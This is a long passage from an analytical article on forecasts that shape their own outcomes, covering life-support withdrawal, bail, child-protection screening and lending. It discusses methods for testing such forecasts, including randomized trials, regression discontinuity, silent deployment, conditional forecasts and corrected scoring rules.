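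Separating the forecast from the decision avoids some of this conflict. In one simulation in *Actions Have Consequences*, a model estimated the outcome of each prediction it might issue. The researchers could use the same model to pursue either accuracy or a preferred outcome by changing only the rule for choosing among the predictions. This resembles a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of recovery under each possible action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete so that people can use their conditional forecasts to choose the best action. It also considers how forecasts affect the welfare of the people who request them.

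Even with a better forecast, the hospital still has to decide what counts as welfare. A penalty based only on deaths, for example, doesn't account for whether a patient would have accepted survival with severe disability.

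## The same problem in bail, child protection and lending

Courts, child-protection agencies and lenders also act on forecasts about people, then learn from records that their own actions have shaped. Jailing a defendant mostly prevents the predicted offense, while a child-protection agency helps cause the event its model predicts. Refusing a loan does neither, but the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

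### What detention hides

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. Many judges consult a tool that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools, according to a 2019 figure cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

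As with life support, only over-optimistic forecasts can be seen to be wrong. A judge can't find out that a detention was unnecessary, because a person in jail has no chance to turn up for court voluntarily or stay out of trouble.

But a researcher who sees that a defendant was in jail until trial knows that the outcome is missing. When a patient dies after withdrawal of life support, the record shows a death, which looks like the missing outcome. Counting every detained defendant as an offender would be an obvious error, yet biomedical researchers routinely do the equivalent when they count patients who die after withdrawal as patients who would have died anyway.

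### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, and researchers can use those differences to test a model without guessing what detained defendants would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this method contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It requires cases to reach judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

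Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each see 1,000 defendants. Judge A releases 900 and Judge B releases 700. The researchers take the 900 people Judge A released, whose outcomes are all known, and rank them by the model's risk score. They then remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the model had detained them, which leaves 700 releases, as many as Judge B made.

| | Released | Missed court |
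|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 180 |
| Judge B | 700 | 119 |
| Judge A's releases, without the model's 200 riskiest | 700 | 90 |

By being stricter than Judge A, Judge B prevented 61 missed court appearances, and the model would have prevented 90. The comparison holds even if the judges noticed things missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court.

However, the third row describes a lenient judge and a model working together, because the 100 people Judge A detained stay in jail. The method can't show what would happen if the model released some of those 100 people, or if it released more than 90% of defendants. The method also needs a lenient judge with many cases, or the result will mostly reflect chance. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice.

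Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used such comparisons and a broader simulation to study bail in New York City. In their main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. They estimated that releasing defendants according to an algorithm's ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

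Those larger figures depend on a stronger assumption than contraction does. An algorithm that re-ranks everybody would release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. Suppose the model in the example would release 60 of the 100 people whom Judge A detained, and that 15% of released defendants with similar records missed court. The simulation would count 9 missed appearances. But if Judge A had detained those 60 because of unrecorded threats or plans to flee, half of them, or 30, might have missed court. The simulation would then undercount missed appearances by 21, which is most of the model's apparent advantage of 29 over Judge B.

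Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges improve on an algorithm's bail recommendations by overriding them. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most of their overrides no better than random, while the other 10% did better. So most judges in that setting had little useful private information, but a researcher would be wrong to assume that none did.

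Another analysis, of 758,027 decisions in New York City, concluded that at least 32% of judges made choices inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. Roughly, this means that no stable way of weighing the harms of jail against the risks of release would explain their choices. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports this as a sign that those judges might benefit from machine learning, but says the outcome would not necessarily be better.

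Researchers who doubt that records capture everything a judge knew can report a range instead of one figure. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops ways to estimate such ranges. If an analyst assumes that the 60 detained people would have missed court at least as often as similar released defendants but no more than twice as often, the estimate for the detained group is 9 to 18 missed appearances. The range reflects uncertainty about the missing outcomes, but it still depends on the assumption, and in the example the true figure of 30 lies outside it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single figure by assuming the same two conditions as reweighting in the coma data, that recorded facts explain the decisions and that every kind of person had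 some chance of release.

### Could doctors be compared in the same way?

Doctors also differ in how readily they stop treating a patient, and which doctor is on duty is partly a matter of chance. Researchers could identify the doctors who most often continue treatment, rank their patients by a model's forecast, and count how many of the lowest-ranked patients recovered.

This comparison is harder to make in hospitals than in court for three reasons. First, a defendant usually has one bail hearing before one judge, whereas several doctors and a family may share a decision about life support over many days. Second, few American doctors continue treatment for nearly everyone, so the method would reveal little about the patients with the worst forecasts. Third, the comparison assumes that decision makers affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. *Learning with Selectively Labeled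 Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by treating the assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets which decision but has no other effect on the outcome. A doctor who persists longer may also give better care in other ways, which would violate the assumption.

In some cases no decision maker is lenient, for example when the law makes certain defendants ineligible for bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that the usual corrections fail in such cases, and proposes learning from experts' agreement instead. If experienced decision makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the model is trained as if the outcome were bad. This may be sensible where experts have had the chance to learn from their errors. In coma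 cases, it would count deaths after routine withdrawal of life support as failures to recover, which is the mistake researchers were trying to remove.

### A child-protection model that predicts removal

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which scores each report from 1 to 20 using administrative records. As of 2026, the county's website still describes the tool as in use.

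That website, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS), describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the department's research review (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as a prediction of whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal may often follow serious harm, but a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

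The distinction matters because the county's response to the score can affect whether a child is removed. Suppose 100 families have identical circumstances. If the county investigates, 20% of such families lose a child within two years. If it doesn't, 10% still do, because of later reports. Investigating 60 families therefore results in 16 removals. If high scores lead the county to investigate 90, there are 19. The three extra removals count as correct predictions, whether the investigators found real danger or merely looked harder.

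An investigation can also bring help that keeps a family together, in which case the forecast helps prevent the outcome it predicted. When the county dismisses a report with a low score, undetected abuse leaves the same record as a safe home. So a mistakenly optimistic forecast can go uncorrected here, as a mistakenly pessimistic one does in intensive care.

The county keeps the score from investigators and caseworkers, so the score can't directly influence how they assess a family or whether they seek removal. But it still affects which families are investigated.

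Allegheny County DHS (2019) explains that an earlier version of the tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again (re-referral). The county dropped that outcome, partly because high scores could reflect problems other than serious abuse or neglect. It had also compared scores with children's medical visits for injuries, and found that the re-referral model added nothing useful to the removal model. This comparison is valuable because the agency doesn't decide whether a child is injured. Removal, the remaining target, is closer to serious harm than a new report is, but it also depends more on the agency's actions.

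### How screeners use the score

The software sometimes shows screeners a default decision instead of a number. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, it labels the report "high-risk protocol" and selects investigation by default. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, it selects dismissal. Supervisors can override either default, and Allegheny County DHS reports that they do so regularly. In an early study, they overrode about a quarter of the investigations selected because of high scores.

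During the tool's first year, a software fault caused some reports to appear with the wrong score, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues test how closely screeners followed the tool. They found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which screeners couldn't see, better than the wrong ones they were shown. The screeners must have drawn on other information about the families.

The score still seems to have influenced screeners. After the county introduced it, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the lowest-risk ones. In interviews, some said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. They also didn't know which data it used, and some reran it with slightly altered information to work out how it behaved. The county has changed its protocols over the years, so evidence from the first year may not show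 how strongly the current defaults affect decisions.

The county's review concludes that the tool has improved screening and reduced racial disparities. It cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, who estimated that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. The gap in removals after investigation fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. These results are evidence against the fear that the tool would amplify existing disparities, but they can't show whether the remaining removals were necessary. A randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, measured hospitalizations for injury, which depend less on agency decisions. The gap between Black and white children was 56% smaller with the tool.

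Evidence from before a model is used also avoids the feedback. In California, researchers compared a trial model with the manual risk assessment that agencies already used. Of the 7% of children whom the model ranked as most at risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen by the manual method. The model's scores did not influence those placements. But agencies made the placement decisions, so the result shows that the model could predict what agencies would do, and only indirectly which children were in danger.

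### Buying information with doubtful loans

If a lender retrains its model only on applicants it accepted, the model's errors can become permanent. The lender can guard against this by approving some applicants it would normally refuse and seeing whether they repay, an option that courts and hospitals mostly lack.

Suppose each repaid loan earns $100 and each default costs $600. Lending breaks even when about 86% of borrowers repay. The lender's model predicts that 80% of a group of 5,000 applicants a year would repay, so the lender refuses them all. To test the prediction, the lender could approve 200 of them at random. If the model is right, the lender can expect to lose $40 per loan, or $8,000 in total. If 92% would repay, the lender can expect to gain $44 per loan and discover that lending to the whole group would earn $220,000 a year.

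The sample is large enough to be useful. If the true repayment rate is 80%, there is only about a 2% chance that enough of the 200 will repay to make the group look profitable. If it is 92%, the lender will almost certainly see that the group is profitable. The lender can cap its losses by making the loans small, and it can stop the test at any time. A default may damage a borrower's credit, but the borrowers have chosen to apply.

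Inconsistent staff can produce similar information by accident. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that a model can learn from noisy human decisions because they act as unplanned experiments. Before the AFST, Allegheny County's screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. That was poor screening, but it left a record of both choices for low-risk and high-risk reports. The tool is meant partly to make screening more consistent, and the more it succeeds, the less later models can learn from the records.

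Deliberate experiments are much harder to defend when money can't make up for a mistake. A court could release a random sample of defendants it considered dangerous, but their victims would not have agreed to the risk. To run a similar experiment, a child-protection agency would have to leave some children in homes it believed were unsafe. Investigating a sample of low-scoring families would be less dangerous, though still intrusive.

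Continuing to treat a coma patient after a forecast of a poor outcome is like approving a doubtful loan. Doctors can still withdraw treatment later, but the patient can't consent to continued treatment and might not have wanted it. This ethical objection is weakest when the forecast is uncertain. Guidelines already recommend further observation for patients with fewer than two bad signs, so doctors who follow them also learn some of the outcomes that early withdrawal would have left unknown.

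### Cause, concealment and reversal

| Action | Does it cause the predicted outcome? | Does it hide what would have happened otherwise? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing life support | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detaining a defendant | No, it mostly prevents it | Yes | The person can go free but can't get the time back |
| Investigating a family | Sometimes, by leading to removal | Yes, for that report | The agency can close the case, but not undo the intrusion |
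| Removing a child | Yes, removal is the predicted outcome | Yes | The child may return, but the separation can do lasting harm |
| Refusing a loan | No | Yes | Usually, if the applicant can borrow later |

All five actions hide an outcome, so the other fields have the same missing-data problem as medicine. Among these, false confirmation occurs mainly in child protection, where the agency's actions help produce the event that counts as a correct forecast. In bail and lending, forecasts look confirmed only if someone uses the forecasts themselves to fill in the missing outcomes.

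Reversibility affects how well researchers can check a forecast later. People denied parole usually leave prison when their sentences end, and researchers have used their later arrests to check an algorithm's forecasts. The check is imperfect because those people are older by then and have spent longer in prison. Researchers can't do even this for a patient who died after treatment was withdrawn.

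## How to test a forecast that changes its own outcome

Nobody can know whether a particular patient would have recovered if doctors had not withdrawn life support, but a hospital can test whether its patients do better or worse as a group when their doctors see a forecast. The most reliable way is to randomly choose which doctors see it. Other tests are cheaper but depend on stronger assumptions or reveal less about patients whose treatment ended.

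### Randomizing access to the forecast

In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which hospitals, wards or doctors can see the forecast, then compare average patient outcomes between the groups with and without it. They randomize whole groups because a doctor who sees forecasts for half of her patients may start to treat the other half differently too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to use. It works for irreversible actions because researchers don't need to know which individuals would have recovered without them. They must assume that the forecasts don't influence care in the comparison group, but this assumption can fail when staff or patients move between wards.

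In the worked example of 1,000 comatose patients, 332 recover if doctors treat everyone, and 300 recover if doctors withdraw care from the 400 with pessimistic forecasts. A large enough trial would detect this loss even though the forecasts look more accurate. But a trial measures only what the forecast adds to existing practice. If doctors in the comparison group already withdraw care from the same 400 patients, 300 of every 1,000 recover in both groups, and the trial shows no harm.

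To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 332 to 300 recoveries per 1,000, researchers would need about 3,300 patients in each group. They would need roughly twice as many if each hospital contributed 50 patients and patients at the same hospital had slightly similar outcomes (a correlation of 0.02). The trial can be much smaller if researchers also calculate forecasts for the comparison group, hide them from doctors, and compare only patients with pessimistic forecasts. Of these patients, 8% recover when the forecast is hidden and none recover when doctors see it, so about 100 per group would be enough, before allowing for similarities within hospitals. This smaller trial would miss any effect on patients with hopeful forecasts.

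Researchers have used hidden forecasts in this way for patients on ordinary wards. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), a study of 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, researchers either sent an algorithm's warnings to the rapid response team or hid them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a similar comparison, in which patients were less likely to die within 30 days in units that received alerts than in units where they were suppressed.

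If a hospital wants all its wards to end up with the forecast, it can use a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards start without the forecast and get it at randomly chosen times. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for such a trial in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. More wards have the forecast late in the study than early on, so researchers must separate its effect from other changes over time.

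### A trial of warnings based on nurses' records

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. CONCERN relies on patterns in nurses' records, because nurses tend to check on patients more often when something worries them. It shows the patient's nurses and doctors a green, yellow or red symbol. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to display the symbol and 37 to provide usual care, for a year at each of two American health systems.

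There were 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 265 in 27,869 stays with usual care, or about 5.5 and 9.5 per 1,000. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common with CONCERN. Staff seem to have responded to warnings by giving more care, which would make the forecasts self-defeating.

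The trial provides little evidence about forecasts that lead doctors to give less care. Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order before any of the events the trial counted. The exclusion appears to cover orders that doctors wrote after the symbol was on display. If a red symbol led to such an order and the patient then died, the death would not have counted against CONCERN.

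The analysis also stopped at each patient's first bad event. If a patient went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there, the researchers counted the transfer but not the death. Since transfers were more common with CONCERN, this could explain some of the apparent fall in deaths. A trial of coma forecasts would need to count every death and record orders limiting treatment as possible effects of the forecast.

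Other trials of warning systems have had mixed results. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) combined randomized trials and found no clear effect of predictive models on deaths. The odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 2.31, and they had very low confidence in the estimate. The combined analysis did not include CONCERN, which covered intensive care units as well as wards. They also give a corrected figure for how much CONCERN shortened hospital stays, about 4% instead of the 11% first reported.

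*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a Taiwanese trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. A model read hospital patients' electrocardiograms and warned their doctors about those at high risk of dying. Deaths within 90 days were 17% lower with the warnings, according to Topol in *When medical AI is lifesaving*. A forecast of death can therefore save lives when doctors respond by doing more, but this result doesn't show that it would be safe where doctors respond by stopping treatment.

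### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

When treatment depends on whether a score crosses a threshold, researchers can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. Suppose a hospital withdraws care if the forecast chance of recovery is below 5%. Patients with forecasts of 4.9% and 5.1% are nearly alike, so if the forecasts are accurate and both groups get the same treatment, about 5% of each should recover. If 5% recover above the threshold and none below it, withdrawal probably explains the difference.

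The comparison works only if staff can't nudge scores across the threshold and no other decision depends on the same threshold. It can be used for irreversible actions because patients just above the threshold are still treated, but it provides no evidence about patients far below it, such as those with a forecast of 0%. It also needs many patients close to the threshold. Detecting a difference between 5% and 0% would take at least 160 patients on each side, and more if doctors often overrode the threshold.

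*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) used this design at an American hospital where a high score triggered an alert and a joint response by nurses and doctors. The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to four units. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

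Two of those three events are decisions by staff, and the alert could have changed when staff made them without changing how sick patients became. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who summarized the study for *The Hospitalist*, noted that deaths did not fall and that the study could not separate the model's effect from the effect of the joint response. Fewer transfers to intensive care are also not always a good sign, since in CONCERN transfers rose while the measured risk of death fell.

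The usual threshold comparison assumes that the model and the threshold stay fixed. If a hospital updates them, one patient's treatment and outcome can affect the score that a later patient receives. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, developed a version that allows for updates. The method has three steps:

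1. For each patient, calculate the scores that the patient would have received under the different versions of the model and threshold used during the study.
2. Use these sets of scores to estimate how outcomes vary with risk, separately for patients who received the intervention and those who did not.
3. Predict both outcomes for each patient, then average the difference over patients whose score under the current version is close to the threshold.

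A patient who scored 12% in January might have scored 9% under the June version. With a threshold of 10%, that patient would have received the intervention in January but not in June. Comparing patients whose scores are similar under every version prevents the researchers from mistaking a change in the model for a change in the patients.

The researchers tested the method in simulations based on American health survey data. In one, a clinic referred patients to a heart disease prevention program if their predicted risk reached a threshold, which it adjusted after every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30%. The threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true effect of 24.7.

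The method assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that the kinds of patients and their responses to treatment stay the same over time. A new therapy for brain injury would break the second assumption. Researchers also need every version of the model and each patient's original data. Even when the model is updated, the comparison still requires some patients near the threshold to stay on life support, because otherwise there would be no treated patients to compare with the others.

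### Running the forecast silently

Before releasing a model, a hospital can record the model's forecasts without showing them to anyone who treats the patients. Researchers then compare the forecasts with what happens. The forecasts can't influence care, so this is a fair test of how well the model predicts outcomes under the hospital's existing treatment policy. It can't show how doctors would respond to the forecasts.

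Doctors' own forecasts still affect outcomes when the model runs silently. Suppose the model gives the same 400 patients in the worked example a poor prognosis, and doctors who haven't seen it withdraw care from 300 of them for their own reasons. If the other 100 are typical, 8 recover. The silent test then records 8 recoveries among 400 patients (2%) instead of 32 (8%), and a false positive rate of 2.6% instead of 9.6%. As Wilkinson warned about studies that hide a new test's results, the more closely the model agrees with the doctors, the more accurate it will appear.

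The most useful patients to follow in a silent test are the 100 whom the model rated as hopeless but doctors kept treating. They are the patients most likely to lose treatment if the hospital releases the forecast, and 8 of them recover. A hospital that reported only overall accuracy would miss this risk. Doctors may have kept treating these patients because they saw hopeful signs missing from the model's data, so the recovery rate may not apply to the other 300.

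Researchers could reduce the contamination by running the model silently in hospitals where doctors rarely withdraw life support, such as the Korean and Italian hospitals that Lagebrant and colleagues used for comparison. They would then have to assume that recovery rates there apply to the hospital where the model would be used.

### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

An ordinary forecast describes what usually happened to similar patients under whatever treatment they received. Developers can instead build a model that predicts what would happen under a specific treatment, for example the chance of recovery if all support continues for two weeks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of model for improving treatment decisions.

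To test it, researchers compare its predictions with outcomes among patients who received that treatment, and give more weight to kinds of patients who seldom did. Suppose a model predicts an average recovery rate of 22% for 100 patients if treatment continues. Their doctors treat some of them and withdraw care from the rest:

| | Milder injury | Severe injury | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
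| Treatment continued | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Recovered | 15 (30%) | 1 (10%) | 16 (27%) |

The 27% recovery rate among treated patients makes the model's 22% forecast look too pessimistic, but severely injured patients make up only 17% of those treated, compared with 40% of all 100 patients. If untreated patients would have recovered at the same rate as treated patients with equally severe injuries, the rate for all 100 would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, which matches the forecast.

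That calculation makes the same two assumptions as weighting in clinical trials, that the records explain the treatment decisions and that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains how ordinary care violates both. Doctors act on informal impressions of frailty and on family wishes that nobody writes down. Fixed protocols, such as one that always starts dialysis above a certain blood level, leave no similar patients untreated.

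Repeated decisions make the problem harder, because treatment on one day affects the test results that guide treatment on the next. Sedating a comatose patient, for example, can weaken the reflexes that doctors use to decide whether to continue treatment. The assumptions then have to hold at every decision.

This is the weakest of the tests for irreversible decisions. In the example, the estimate for 40 severely injured patients depends on a single recovery among the 10 whose treatment continued. If doctors kept treating those 10 because of hopeful signs missing from the records, the true recovery rate for the other 30 could be close to zero. If no severely injured patients had stayed on treatment, the model's prediction for them would be an extrapolation that nobody could check.

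### Conditional forecasts

Forecasting each treatment's outcome separately also solves the logical problem that sometimes no single forecast can be correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid-19 example in which policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of 10% leads to many.

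A conditional forecast avoids the problem by giving a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both figures are correct whatever the policymakers decide, because the forecast affects cases only through their decision. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the action is known. They prove that if researchers know only which factors can affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast influences the outcome entirely through the actions.

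For a comatose patient, a conditional forecast might be an 8% chance of recovery with continued treatment and 0% without it. A single forecast of 0% could come true solely because doctors acted on it, whereas with the conditional forecast the family can see that withdrawing treatment would give up an 8% chance of recovery. But "continued treatment" has to be defined precisely. If doctors keep a patient on a ventilator but stop offering dialysis because the forecast was poor, the forecast has affected the outcome even though treatment nominally continued.

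Conditional forecasts can also prevent some of the harm from retraining. If a model learns the 8% figure only from patients whose treatment continued, a new policy of withdrawing care from other patients doesn't lower the figure, as long as the treated patients remain typical. Boeken and colleagues show that under suitable conditions such a model is correct and stable after one round of training, but only for actions that people still take.

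### Scoring a forecast for the action nobody took

After doctors choose an action, they can score only the forecast for that action. A forecaster can exploit this by making a hard-to-predict option look bad. In an example adapted from Boeken and colleagues, a doctor picks whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of success. Treatment A actually works half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time.

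| | Honest forecasts | Misleading forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for B | 25% | 25% |
| Treatment chosen | A | B |
| Actual chance of success | 50% | 25% |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The misleading forecaster gets the better score because the outcome of B is easier to predict. The forecast for B is accurate, and since nobody receives A, nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false. The incentive to mislead is stronger with life support, because death after withdrawal is almost perfectly predictable. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honest conditional forecasts if the forecasts may influence the decision at all.

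One remedy is to reward the forecaster for the result of the decision. In the example, honest forecasts lead to success half the time and misleading ones a quarter of the time, so honest forecasts earn a higher reward on average. However, any pair of forecasts that ranks A above B earns the same reward, including 90% and 10%. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy corrects the forecast for the chosen treatment, as long as the bonus is too small to make the worse treatment worth recommending. The forecast for the other treatment can still be wrong. For life support, someone would first have to decide how to value survival with severe disability.

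A second remedy removes the part of the Brier score that depends on how predictable the outcome is. With several patients who received the same forecast and the same treatment, researchers can estimate the remaining part, which measures the gap between the forecast and the true rate:

(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ (number of patients − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the observed rate. On average, a correct forecast scores zero whether the outcome is easy or hard to predict. In the table, an honest forecaster and a misleading one would both score zero, so lying would no longer improve a forecaster's score, but it wouldn't lower it either. If a forecaster falsely gives comatose patients no chance of recovery and doctors withdraw care from all of them, this method can't detect the error.

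Researchers can expose misleading forecasts only if each action sometimes happens. If the doctor usually follows the forecasts but has a known chance of choosing either treatment, researchers can divide each score by the probability of the treatment chosen. Suppose the doctor gives the apparently better treatment 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. A score from the rarer choice then counts ten times, and a score from the common choice counts about 1.1 times. The expected total is 0.44 for the honest forecasts and 0.53 for the misleading ones, and the lower score is better.

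The rarer one of the choices is, the less reliable the method becomes, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the result. The method also requires the correct probability of each choice. Researchers know these probabilities if they assign treatments at random, but must estimate them if they rely on differences between doctors, as in the comparison of strict and lenient judges. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method can estimate the weights without bias.

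Since randomizing life support itself is hard to defend, a trial could instead randomize a decision that doctors and families consider open, such as whether to reassess an uncertain case after three days or seven. That would test forecasts for patients whose prognosis is unclear. The predicted outcome of continued care would remain largely untested for patients with the worst forecasts, because nobody is willing to leave their treatment to chance.

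### What to record after release

Most hospitals will not run a trial for every model, so they need records that let them notice harm. Yin and colleagues recommend that researchers studying alerts measure whether clinicians acknowledged them, how soon they assessed the patient, why they did not respond, and how often an alert changed a decision. For a forecast that might end treatment, a hospital would need at least the following:

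| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The forecast, its time, the patient data used and the version of the model | Researchers can recalculate the score under other versions |
| Who saw the forecast, and when | It could not have influenced decisions made before anyone saw it |
| What doctors did, and when, including partial limits on treatment | A change in treatment policy becomes visible |
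| The reason for the decision | Withdrawal because of a poor prognosis is different from withdrawal because of organ failure or the patient's wishes |
| Survival and level of function, at the same fixed times for everyone | Early deaths don't hide later recoveries, and severe disability isn't counted as full recovery |

The written reason may be incomplete, since a doctor who has seen a forecast may not know how much it influenced the decision. It therefore helps to have doctors record their own estimate before they see the model's. When the two differ, the hospital could then check which one the treatment followed.

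Tracking accuracy alone can miss harm, because the AUC can rise when a model harms patients. Suppose doctors withdrew care from half of the 400 patients with poor forecasts before a model's release, and from 80% afterwards. If 8% of those still treated recover in both periods, the number of recoveries falls from 16 to about 6. The measured false positive rate also falls, from 5% to 2%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement. If it also tracked how often doctors withdrew care from patients with similar forecasts, it would see a sharp change and could investigate before there were enough deaths to be sure of the cause.

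Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a model's release is also useful, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may change at the same time, or outcomes may already have been improving. If survival was rising by two percentage points a year and a harmful model reduces it by one, a before-and-after comparison still shows a gain. Withholding the forecast from some randomly chosen wards would reveal the loss.

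### What regulators ask for

Regulators' plans have focused on accuracy. In 2024, van Amsterdam and colleagues examined two sets of principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one on good practice in machine learning (2021) and one on planning changes to a model in advance (2023). Both call for monitoring after release to keep patients safe, but this monitoring seems to focus on how well the model predicts. A paper from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on AI in the life cycle of medicines also recommended planned monitoring, but only of predictive performance.

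Actual monitoring has been less extensive than these plans call for. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of FDA-approved AI tools lack prospective surveillance. They also note that most risk models enter use based on their accuracy, without a rigorous study of whether they help patients.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. This fits a survival model that keeps retraining on deaths its own forecasts helped to cause. It fits less well if the model is never retrained but patients are harmed because its forecasts lead doctors to withdraw treatment sooner.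 The provision itself also doesn't require developers to compare patients' outcomes with and without the forecast.

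## Rules for acting on a forecast when the action cannot be undone

Doctors and families still have to decide when to act on a forecast, however well researchers have tested it. They can't avoid this decision by waiting for certainty, because continued treatment can leave a patient alive in a state he would have refused.

### Withdrawing care under uncertainty

Wilkinson argues that forecasts inevitably fulfill themselves when doctors withdraw treatment from patients who had some chance of survival, but that this alone does not make withdrawal wrong. He distinguishes what doctors ought to do given their evidence from what they ought to do if they knew all the facts. If a patient is extremely likely to die, withdrawal can be right given the evidence even if that patient would have lived. Doctors may have other grounds for stopping, such as the patient's wishes, the burden of treatment, or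 the fair use of scarce resources.

Some outcomes may also be worse than death from the patient's point of view. Wilkinson gives an example in which survival without impairment is worth 1 and death after withdrawal is worth 0. Survival with severe impairment is worth −0.5, and death after a long hospital stay is worth −0.3. If the last two each have a 10% chance, the value of continuing treatment is

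chance of good recovery − (0.1 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.3) = chance of good recovery − 0.08.

Withdrawal is therefore better if the chance of a good recovery is below 8%, but this threshold depends on the patient's values. It falls to 3% for someone who considers severe impairment no worse than death. Someone who rates life with severe impairment at +0.3 would want treatment to continue however small the chance of a good recovery.

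A forecast of a "poor outcome" doesn't account for which outcomes the patient would accept. Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, note that until 2006 most studies of coma prognosis counted severe disability as a good outcome. In a 2020 review, 90 of 94 studies counted it as a poor one. So a test can correctly predict a poor outcome for a patient who would have accepted living with severe disability.

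Continuing treatment risks serious harm to a patient who would not have accepted severe disability. Among the matched Korean and Italian patients with two or more bad signs, none recovered well, and 15–25% survived with severe disability. Using Wilkinson's values, the average loss is about 0.08 to 0.13 per patient. The decision to continue can also be hard to reverse, because some comatose patients start to breathe without a ventilator, and there may then be little life support left to withdraw.

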